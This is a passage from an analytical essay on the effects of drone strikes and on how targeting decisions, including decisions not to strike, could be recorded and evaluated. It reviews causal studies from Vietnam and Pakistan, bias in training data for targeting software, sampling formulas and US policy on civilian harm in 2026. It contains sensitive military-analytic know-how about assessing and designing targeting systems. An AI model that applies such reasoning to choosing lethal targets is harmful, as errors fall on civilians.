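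This comes closer to testing an alternative than the bombing comparison does, because the Marines used other methods in place of heavy firepower. But the main comparison covered only 302 hamlets, and the two services also rotated their officers differently. It also can't show whether the schools, the patrols or the lighter use of force made the difference. The researchers note that it doesn't show whether the Marines' approach was better than staying out of the war.

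Research on other wars has produced different answers, so an estimate from one war is a weak guide to another, even when the method is sound. Dell and Querubin cite a 2009 study by the political scientist Jason Lyall, which found that insurgent attacks fell substantially in Chechen villages after Russian forces shelled them. Lyall argued that the shelling was close to random, partly because the soldiers who fired the guns were often drunk. His study is serious evidence on the other side, and like the bombing study, it compares whole villages, some shelled and some not. Dell and Querubin also cite research in which civilian deaths caused by counterinsurgent forces in Afghanistan were followed by more insurgent violence over the next six weeks to six months, while similar deaths in Iraq were not.

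### Drone strikes on calm and windy days

The United States carried out 420 drone strikes in Pakistan from 2006 to 2016, nearly all in the tribal areas along the Afghan border. In *Gone with the wind*, Mahmood and Jetter (2023) used daily wind conditions to estimate how the strikes affected terrorism.

A simple count of attacks after each strike could mislead in either direction. *Military Intervention via Drone Strikes* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, explains that the United States might strike because it expects an attack, which would make strikes seem to cause attacks. Militants who are moving camp might also be easier to hit but too busy to attack anyone, which would make strikes seem to reduce attacks.

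Drones fly poorly in strong gusts, so wind can prevent a strike for reasons unrelated to the militants' plans. If more terrorist attacks follow calm days than windy ones, and wind has no other influence on terrorism, the extra strikes on calm days are the likely cause. As in the Vietnam example, dividing the difference in attacks by the difference in strikes gives an estimate of the effect per strike.

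An ordinary comparison showed no relationship between strikes and later attacks. Mahmood and Jetter estimated with the wind method that drone strikes caused up to 19 percent of all terrorist attacks in Pakistan during the period, with more than 3,000 deaths. Anti-American protests increased after strikes. Articles about drones in a leading newspaper expressed more anger, though also more positive emotion.

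The alternative to a strike here is a day when the weather prevented one, in a country where strikes continued for years. High wind might delay a strike only until the wind dropped. The method therefore can't show what would have happened if the United States had decided to leave a particular man alone for good, or had ended the campaign.

A more serious weakness is that the main finding did not hold in a check that allowed for differences between years. Haddad, Hennicke and colleagues (2023) found this in *Comment on "Gone with the Wind"*, where they reran the analysis and reproduced every published figure. The finding held in the other three checks they added.

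The reason is that wind was a much weaker predictor of strikes in the new analysis. The F-statistic, which measures how well wind predicts strikes, fell from 19.4 in the original analysis to 1.06 in the new one. Researchers commonly want it to be at least 10. Less windy years happened to have more strikes, but within a given year, windy days did not reliably have fewer. In 2013 and 2014, windier days were sometimes associated with more strikes.

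The original estimate therefore depends heavily on comparing one year with another, and years can differ in many ways besides wind, such as how strong militant groups were. After the adjustment, the estimated effect of strikes on terrorism became negative, but it was too uncertain to support either side. I would not rely on the 19 percent figure without other evidence.

### Clouds and suicide bombings

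Saeed and Spagat, in *The Impact of Drone Warfare on Suicide Bombings in Pakistan*, tried several natural experiments and found that wind was not the best predictor of strikes. They used cloud cover and rain over North Waziristan, the tribal district they studied, and the date a major drone base in Pakistan closed. They counted only suicide bombings, which they consider the best documented form of militant violence, but counted them across the whole country.

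They estimated that each drone strike from July 2008 to the end of 2016 led to at least one additional suicide bombing within a month, usually within 400 kilometres. By this estimate, 27 to 33 percent of the suicide bombings in that period were reactions to drone strikes. Strikes that killed militant leaders provoked especially large reactions.

This supports the view that strikes backfired, and uses better measures of the weather. But the closure of a base happened only once, so anything else that changed around the same time could distort the comparison between earlier and later months, much as differences between years could distort the wind study. Clouds and rain are less prone to this problem because they vary from day to day. As with wind, the comparison is with strikes that bad weather prevented or postponed. The outcome is violence across a country, so the estimate can't show which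 strikes were worth making.

### Studies that found less violence

*The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (Johnston and Sarbahi, 2016) examined strikes and terrorism in north-west Pakistan from 2007 to 2011. Attacks became less frequent and less deadly around the time of a strike. Militants also killed fewer tribal elders, whom they often suspected of helping their enemies. Attacks in neighbouring areas fell slightly, when they should have risen if militants had simply moved there.

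Those benefits matter to people who live in the tribal areas. The researchers caution that their results give no reason to expect the decline to last beyond the week of the strike. They also had no data on whether strikes increased recruitment. Saeed and Spagat add that the analysis treats the timing of strikes as unrelated to the militants' activity, although Pakistani intelligence was secretly helping the CIA choose targets.

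*Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, by Mir and Moore, examines the effects of the drone campaign as a whole. In the year before the campaign began, the affected area had about 21 insurgent attacks and 100 casualties a month. Mir and Moore associate the campaign with nine to 13 fewer attacks and 51 to 86 fewer casualties a month. The drop in attacks, roughly half, is as notable as any result in the studies that found strikes backfired.

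The damage from the strikes was too small to explain the whole reduction, and Mir and Moore attribute much of the reduction to anticipation. Saeed and Spagat put the share that Mir and Moore attributed to anticipation at 75 percent, and explain that militants moved around less and trusted each other less because they expected to be hit. The campaign thus affected many people who were not struck.

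Fighters who avoid the tribal areas may carry out attacks elsewhere. *The drawbacks of drones* reports that when strikes killed militants, the survivors were encouraged to move their operations to cities, where they knew the area less well and the government was stronger. They attacked more civilians there, while attacks on government targets did not fall. Civilian deaths from the strikes had no discernible effect on terrorism, which is evidence against the idea that anger over those deaths was the main cause of the increase.

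### Can both sides be right?

The studies of Pakistan measured different things, so some of the disagreement is only apparent.

| Study | What it compares | Where and when it counts violence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmood and Jetter | Calm and windy days | All Pakistan, following days and weeks | More terrorism |
| Saeed and Spagat | Better and worse conditions for drones | All Pakistan, following month | More suicide bombings |
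| Johnston and Sarbahi | Periods with and without strikes | North-west Pakistan, same week | Less terrorism |
| Mir and Moore | The affected area with and without the drone campaign | That area, month by month | Fewer insurgent attacks |
| *The drawbacks of drones* | More and fewer militants killed by strikes | Cities | More attacks on civilians |

A drone campaign could reduce violence even if each additional strike increased it. Suppose an area has 21 attacks a month with no drones overhead. Once the campaign starts, militants hide their phones and stop gathering, and attacks fall to ten. Suppose each strike then angers enough people to cause one more attack. A month with two strikes would have 12 attacks, nine fewer than before the campaign but two more than if the drones had flown without striking.

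A president deciding whether to start the campaign needs the first comparison, and a commander deciding whether to take one more shot needs the second. The two comparisons are linked because militants may stop being afraid if nobody ever fires, so the commander can't assume that holding fire every time would keep attacks at ten a month.

This is interference between cases. If a man stays quiet after a hold because he can hear a drone above his house, his record doesn't show what he would do if the drones left. It may still be the right record for a commander to use if he plans to keep the drone there.

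Some disagreement remains, because Johnston and Sarbahi also examined individual strikes, as the wind and cloud studies did, but found the opposite result. The difference might come from their shorter period, smaller area or how they handled the timing of strikes. The evidence from Pakistan does not support a confident claim that the average strike there made the country safer or more dangerous.

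### A stricter rule for striking

In May 2013, President Obama announced that officials would approve a drone strike outside declared war zones only with near certainty that it would harm no civilians. Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021), in *Double Standards*, studied the effects of this standard in Pakistan. Former officials told them that it had come into use well before the speech, so they looked for a change in July 2011.

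Before that month, strikes killed an average of 11.9 civilians a month, using the midpoint of the reported ranges. Afterwards the average was 1.7. Part of the fall came from a drop in strikes, from about five a month to three, but civilian deaths per strike also fell, from 2.3 to 0.5. The share of the dead reported as combatants rose from 69 to 95 percent. The researchers describe this as hitting only the intended targets, although the figure counts every reported combatant, intended or not.

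To separate the effect of the new standard from the general trend, they compared the months just before July 2011 with those just after, and estimated a sudden drop of about 12 civilian deaths a month. In their more cautious calculation, chance alone would produce a change that large about 7 percent of the time. With a longer comparison period, the estimated drop was 8.5 deaths a month and the corresponding probability was 14 percent. They found no sudden change when they examined individual strikes.

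The way the researchers chose the date also weakens the result. They relied on the officials' memories, but confirmed the date by searching the casualty data for a break. If analysts choose a month because deaths fell around it, a later test for a fall in that month will tend to look stronger than it should.

I still think the stricter standard probably saved lives, given the size of the fall and the interviews about how approval changed. Commanders required positive identification of a target, whereas before they had sometimes struck people for behaving like militants. Combatant deaths did not drop suddenly, so the data don't show that caution made the strikes less effective at killing militants.

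This comparison is between a strict rule and a looser one, and it concerns civilians across the areas under attack. The data don't identify anyone whom the stricter rule spared, so nobody can tell from them how many of those people were fighters or whether any later carried out an attack.

### Single targets and capture

Evidence about individual targets is much scarcer. Saeed and Spagat describe a 2021 study by Anouk Rigterink that compares drone strikes that killed a militant leader with strikes that missed one. Whether a missile hits can depend on luck, so the two groups of strikes may be similar. Saeed and Spagat list her work among the studies that suggest strikes were counterproductive.

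Comparing hits with misses is closer to a commander's decision about one man, but it still uses the wrong alternative, a miss instead of waiting. In the notation for several actions, the study estimates Y(hit) − Y(miss), while the commander wants to know Y(strike) − Y(wait). A missile that misses may kill the man's neighbours, and it certainly warns him that someone is trying to kill him. Without that warning, he might have behaved quite differently.

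None of these studies measures what would have followed a capture. Pakistan is a poor place to look for this evidence because, as Mahmood and Jetter note, it did not allow American troops on the ground. Obama's policy also makes the comparison difficult, because it allowed a strike only when capture was infeasible. If officials followed it, they killed only men they believed they couldn't capture, so there would be no overlap between those men and the ones they thought they could capture.

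Afghanistan and Iraq are more promising, because US special forces carried out hundreds of raids there. But the Haymaker documents, which cover both raids and airstrikes, don't record what the targets' groups did over the following months or how many of the bombed compounds soldiers could have reached.

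## Recording what happens after a decision not to strike

A force that recorded its decisions not to strike and later checked a random sample of them could estimate how many fighters it had left alone, without striking anyone. Measuring what strikes achieve compared with waiting is harder, because the force would have to choose at random whether to strike in some cases.

### What to write down

A force might decide on 1 March to keep watching a compound, then bomb it on 8 March after the cell inside has fired rockets at a town. A file that starts with the strike would leave out the earlier decision to wait, so a usable record has to start when the compound is nominated as a target.

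| Entry | For the compound |
|---|---|
| Nomination | Date and time, the analyst's name, any software score and the version of the software |
| Information seen | A saved copy of the folder and video as they stood on 1 March, with tags for what the analyst noticed |
| Options considered | Strike, wait, raid or jam the radios; no troops near enough for a raid |
| Action ordered, and action carried out | Wait; drone overhead until 8 March |
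| Reason | Doubt that the lorries carried rockets |
| Follow-up after 7 days, 90 days and a year | What the place was on 1 March, what has happened since, and how staff know, or "unknown" |

Staff have to save the information as it stood when the commander decided. If they keep adding to the folder and engineers train a program on the final version, the program will learn from the rocket fire of 4 March, which the commander could not have known about on 1 March.

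The record should also include target nominations still awaiting a decision. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that planners fighting Islamic State in Syria in 2015 told him approval could take over 45 days. During such a wait, the force was in effect holding fire, and the people at the target could leave or attack someone.

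If nobody writes down the reason for a hold, engineers will guess it. In 2010 an American F-16 pilot, Houston Cantwell, was escorting an army convoy in Afghanistan when it came under fire from buildings in a town. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings. He and his wingman held off because their 500-pound bombs would also have destroyed nearby buildings, and the enemy fire was doing little damage. A gunship destroyed the firing positions 15 minutes later. A strike file would contain only the gunship's attack. An engineer who found the pilots' decision and labeled every held target a civilian would mislabel the men in those buildings, who were shooting at Americans.

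Cantwell's decision is public because he described it to a journalist, and the decisions not to strike that officers retell are unlikely to be typical. Deptula recalls another from early in the same war, when restrictive rules led the United States to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. He asks how many people died as a result. Even a full record of what Omar did afterwards wouldn't be enough to answer that question, because the answer depends on how the war would have gone if Omar had died that night.

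The form can make officers more likely to approve a strike. If approving takes one click but refusing requires a written paragraph, a tired officer has an incentive to approve. The force should therefore require officers to choose a reason for either decision from a short list that separates doubt about the target from worry about bystanders, lack of aircraft and hope of a capture.

Some of this recording would take little extra work. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a Palantir program, Target Workbench, that can point out possible civilians near a target and lets the user confirm or reject each finding. If the force stores those answers with the target nomination, it already has a partial record of what the user saw.

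### A random hundred of the 600 holds

In the invented list of 1,000 look-alike nominations, the force struck 400 people, 360 of them fighters, and did not strike the other 600. Based on the strike files alone, the share of fighters on the whole list could be anywhere from 36 to 96 percent.

Suppose the force now picks 100 of the 600 holds at random. A team uses later arrests, captured papers, informants and video to find out whether each person was a fighter or a civilian on the day of the decision. It identifies 30 fighters and 70 civilians. Because the draw was random, 30 percent is a fair estimate for all 600 holds, or 180 fighters. Adding the 360 fighters the force struck gives an estimated 540 fighters, or 54 percent of the list.

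Another draw might have contained 25 fighters, or 36. Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a margin that would cover the true value in about 95 of 100 such draws:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √(1 − n/N).

In this formula, p is the share of fighters in the sample, n is the size of the sample and N is the number of holds. The last factor shrinks the margin because the team has checked a sixth of the holds. With p = 0.3, n = 100 and N = 600, the margin is 8.2 percentage points. Holds make up 60 percent of the list, so the margin for the whole list is 0.6 × 8.2, or about 5 points. The share of fighters on the whole list is therefore probably between 49 and 59 percent, and recall is probably between 61 and 73 percent. The strike files alone were consistent with any recall from 37.5 to 100 percent.

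The first few cases narrow the range most. A sample of only 25 would have cut it from 60 points to about 21. The number of holds hardly affects the precision, so the method suits a fast campaign. If a force held 4,600 nominations a day for 38 days and sampled 20 of them a day, it would end with 760 cases. If about 30 percent of those were fighters, it would know the share of fighters among all its holds to within about 3 points.

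Engineers can also use the sample to correct the training data. Each of the 100 people represents six held people, so engineers count each one six times. The program then learns from 1,000 cases that include 540 fighters (360 + 6 × 30), and its estimate falls from 90 percent to 54 percent.

These figures measure status, not whether the strikes on 360 fighters prevented any attacks or whether strikes on the other 180 would have. The follow-up gives some evidence about outcomes, because it covers what the held fighters' cells did next. But suppose 80 percent of those cells stay quiet for 90 days, compared with 70 percent of the cells the force struck. The force can't conclude that striking made things worse, because its analysts may have held fighters from weaker cells.

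### How follow-up can mislead

People move away, and fighters have more reason than most to disappear. Suppose the team can't trace 15 of the 30 fighters and 5 of the 70 civilians in its sample. Of the 80 people it does identify, 15 are fighters. If it leaves out the missing 20, its estimate for the whole list drops from 54 percent to 47. If it counts them first as all civilians and then as all fighters, the estimate ranges from 45 to 57 percent, before allowing for sampling error. Each untraced person widens that range by 0.6 points, so tracing 100 people thoroughly is better than looking briefly for 300.

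Moving a hold to the strike file when it later becomes a strike causes a similar error. Suppose the force strikes 12 people from the sample within 90 days, 10 of them fighters. If staff move those cases, 20 fighters remain among 88 people, and the estimate for the list falls to 50 percent. Each case should stay in the sample as a hold, under its original date, with the strike recorded as a later event. For the compound, the follow-up would include both the rocket fire of 4 March and the bombing of 8 March.

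Commanders will also want to spend scarce drone hours on the people who worry them most. Suppose the team follows up only the 100 most suspicious holds and finds 60 fighters. If it treated those 100 as typical of all 600 holds, it would estimate that 72 percent of the whole list were fighters. If it made no assumption about the other 500, the range would be 42 to 92 percent, hardly narrower than before.

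The force can satisfy its commanders and still get a sound estimate by following up all 100 of the most suspicious people and a random 50 of the other 500. If 12 of those 50 are fighters, each counts ten times, for a total of 120. Adding the 60 fighters from the suspicious group gives 180 again, with a margin of about 6 points for the whole list. A doctor who biopsies every patient with a positive test and a random tenth of the others can correct the results in the same way.

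The margin of error covers only sampling error, not mistakes about who people were. If the team writes "civilian" whenever it can't prove otherwise and misses half the fighters as a result, it will report 15 fighters and estimate 45 percent for the list. A larger sample would not correct this. The force can limit such mistakes by hiding the original decision and the software's score from the team, and by giving some cases to two teams that don't confer.

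Another objection is that a year of surveillance intrudes on the people in the sample, most of whom are civilians, and that a new misreading could put them back on a target list. The force therefore has reason to start with information it already has and to keep the follow-up team separate from the people who nominate targets.

### Exploration

Even with perfect follow-up, the comparison is between places that people chose to strike and places they chose to leave alone. Researchers who study selective labels address this through exploration, which means making some decisions partly to learn from the results.

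In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) prove that a fixed cutoff can lock in a mistake. If a bank's first rule rejects everyone from a district where most people would repay, a new rule that also rejects them can fit the bank's repayment records as well as the right rule would. The researchers propose rules with some randomness, so that every kind of applicant occasionally gets a loan.

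A doubtful loan can be well worth making. Suppose, using the scoring from *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, that a lender gains 0.2 on a repaid loan and loses 0.8 on a default, so it breaks even when 80 percent of loans are repaid. It starts with no idea of a group's repayment rate, makes two loans to the group and sees both repaid. The standard estimate of the rate is then 75 percent, so the next loan should lose 0.05 on average. But there is a 49 percent chance that the true rate is above 80 percent and the lender could profit from the group for years. If it values each future loan at 99 percent of the one before, knowing the true rate would be worth about 5.2, roughly a hundred times the expected loss on the next loan.

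Kilbertus and colleagues score a rule by how well it performs at the end and leave out the losses incurred while learning, whereas *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* counts them. Under the second approach, a lender who values money now above money later doesn't need to choose anyone at random. In war, the losses during learning would be deaths rather than money, so an armed force can't adopt a method that leaves them out.

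Copying the method used in lending literally would mean bombing a few people whom the force's analysts had taken for civilians, to see who they were. That would be indefensible, and also pointless, since follow-up can identify them alive. But following up on decisions not to strike can't show what would happen if the force waited at the places it would have struck. To learn that, the force would have to withhold a strike.

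The mildest way to record what happens after a decision not to strike is to draw lots when there are more approved targets than aircraft to strike them. Suppose commanders approve 200 targets over a season, rank them about equal, and have aircraft for 100. Half will go unstruck however they are chosen. If the force chooses by lot, it leaves no more targets alone than it otherwise would, and the two halves are comparable. The Vietnam study relied on an accidental version of this, a rounding rule that allotted extra bombing almost by chance. A deliberate lottery would give a force that evidence during the war instead of decades later, which matters because, if its strikes provoke attacks, it will keep losing lives until it finds out.

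The lottery might not show whether the strikes helped, though. If 70 of the 100 struck cells stayed quiet and 65 of the 100 cells not struck did, the difference would be 5 percentage points with a margin of error of about 13, so the strikes could have helped a good deal or done harm. The force would need about 670 targets in each half to reduce the margin to 5 points.

The case against withholding strikes at random is far stronger when the force has enough aircraft to carry them out. In one version of the earlier example of 100 cells, 35 would attack only if left alone and 30 would attack only if struck. By withholding all 100 strikes, the force would permit 35 attacks and avoid 30. The 35 attacks would kill different people from those saved by avoiding the 30, and a commander would have to tell the families of the dead that a lottery had spared the attacker. Unlike patients in a drug trial,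 the residents of a town within rocket range would have no chance to consent.

Exploration also takes judgement away from the commander. Kilbertus and colleagues assume that no unrecorded information influences both the decision and the outcome. If software varied its recommendations at random but commanders overruled it after watching live video, the decision to strike would again depend on the video. Analysts could still fairly compare cases grouped by the software's recommendation, but each override would make a difference between the groups harder to detect.

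It seems defensible to use a lottery to choose among lawful targets that compete for the same aircraft, but not to withhold a strike from a crew that is about to fire, and the force would learn little from withholding it that it couldn't already see. For the cases in between, a force that has never tracked what happens after it decides not to strike has no good reason to start with a lottery, which is riskier than tracking those decisions.

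### Simulation, and software that declines to answer

In a simulation, engineers can test both a strike and a decision not to strike on the same case, which nobody can do in a war. Ruzbahani could try every repair in a simulated chemical plant because engineers know fairly well how such equipment fails. Nobody knows as much about how an armed group reacts to the death of its bomb-maker. If a designer assumes that the group needs 60 days to replace him, the simulation will show 60 days of quiet after a strike, and a reader may mistake the assumption for a finding.

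Simulated cases are more useful for testing whether a program ever recommends holding. Engineers can invent 100 scenes in which a strike would plainly be wrong, such as a convoy of marked ambulances, and count how often the program recommends one. Just Security proposes a similar test, which a targeting algorithm would fail if it recommended striking where a protected emblem, such as the red cross, was present. The proposal would also require commanders to confirm, before using a system, that someone has checked it against local aid workers and civilian conditions. Neither test needs records of past holds. But a program could pass both and still misjudge a farmer with a prepaid phone, who has no protected emblem to mark him as a civilian.

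Designers can also set a program to make no recommendation when it has too few similar labelled cases. In an earlier example, a force struck only people with a visible weapon, and its program might still have given everyone else a 90 percent chance of being a fighter. If the designers had required at least 30 past strikes on similar people, the screen would have shown "no data". Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that predictions with a proper measure of their own uncertainty may avoid the trap they describe.

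That safeguard would not have helped with the 1,000 look-alike nominations. The program had 400 labels for people of exactly that kind, so it would still have returned 90 percent. Counting similar cases shows where labels are missing, but not that analysts chose the labelled cases by watching video that nobody recorded. Officers may also misread a blank as meaning there is no objection to a strike. A force that uses this safeguard should have people fully review every case left blank, and should follow up more of the resulting holds.

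| Method | Who the held people were | What a strike achieves compared with waiting | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random follow-up of holds | Yes | No, unless comparable places were struck | Fighters who can't be traced |
| Lottery among approved targets | No | Yes, on average | Sparing a real attacker |
| Simulation | No | Only what the designers assumed | Taking assumptions for evidence |
| Declining to recommend | No | No | Taking a blank for approval |

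Of the four methods, only random follow-up fills in the missing labels for decisions not to strike, and it exposes nobody to a risk that commanders haven't already accepted.

### What the rules required in late 2026

American rules on civilian harm begin with a strike. The Pentagon's 2022 framework called for a specialised centre to collect strike data, according to ProPublica's *Empty Seat*, and the Pentagon's annual report to Congress counts civilians harmed by US operations. Senators seeking more information are also asking about strikes. A provision in the Senate's defence bill would withhold three quarters of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel money until a committee receives material on several of them, according to Military Times' *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (2026). The material includes investigations of three strikes in Yemen and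 of one on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, that killed at least 165 people, and unedited video of strikes on boats in Latin American waters.

The testing rules seem to leave the same gap. Just Security reports that the Pentagon's guidance on responsible AI stresses ethical principles, and that its Directive 3000.09 requires legal review of autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. It finds no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise aid workers. It also calls on Congress to make the Pentagon disclose which algorithms contributed to incidents of civilian harm, including those that only supported a human decision. Disclosure would help in cases like that of the student killed in Iraq in 2024, but a correct decision not to strike harms nobody, so it would never be reported.

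Two provisions in the 2027 defence bills come closer to the subject. The House version would set up a programme to identify, track and analyse problems that arise when the Pentagon develops, tests or uses AI, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The programme could record some decisions not to strike if officials counted a mistaken nomination as a problem even when a commander had rejected it. In the Senate version, a provision from Senator Mark Kelly would ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. That would settle who decides, but a person with full authority could still leave no record beyond a click. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, judge that important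 gaps in civilian protection remain despite Congress's efforts.

Neither bill had become law by mid-November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House had passed its bill in July, the Senate had not taken up its own, and committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the work starts again under Democratic committee leaders.

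Published accounts of these rules and bills mention no duty to record decisions not to strike or to follow them up. Such a duty may still exist, because directives and test manuals contain far more detail than their summaries, and individual commands may have unpublished procedures.

International practice is similar. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense several published military doctrines into four phases. The last is an assessment of how effective the attack was, so it doesn't apply when the decision is not to strike. The main United Nations talks on this technology concern autonomous weapons, and Blanchard and Bruun recommend that states consider whether decision-support systems need a separate process. The United States and the Netherlands founded a group in 2023 to share methods of reducing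 civilian harm, but ProPublica later reported that no American delegation would attend the group's meeting at NATO headquarters in Brussels.

### The people who would keep the record

The Pentagon's civilian-protection staff would have been well suited to record holds, because part of their job was to argue for them. *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026) describes how they studied who went in and out of a building before a strike. They also sometimes acted as a "red team" that pushed back on proposed strikes, according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that traced half of civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification. A study of harmful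 incidents can count the mistakes that forces made, but counting the mistakes that such staff prevented would require a record of holds.

ProPublica reports that the programme shrank from just under 200 staff to about two dozen, some of them part-time, before the war with Iran began. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had 16 and said it needed at least nine, but was left with one. Its leaders had warned Hegseth's office in writing that cuts would increase the risk of misidentified targets. Hegseth has long complained that lawyers and bureaucrats restrict soldiers too much.

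The central body, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to an unreleased Pentagon document reported by Turse (2026) in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. The document also says that the centre scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the Minab school strike. The centre still exists partly because the law requires it, and only Congress can change that law.

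Part of the programme may return. In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, proposed employing 70 staff and moving the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff, which officials say would give it more influence. Hegseth had not approved the plan by 31 August, according to Fadel and Bowman. Colby wrote that 70 people could investigate civilian harm, report to Congress and handle payments to those harmed, and all three tasks begin after a strike.
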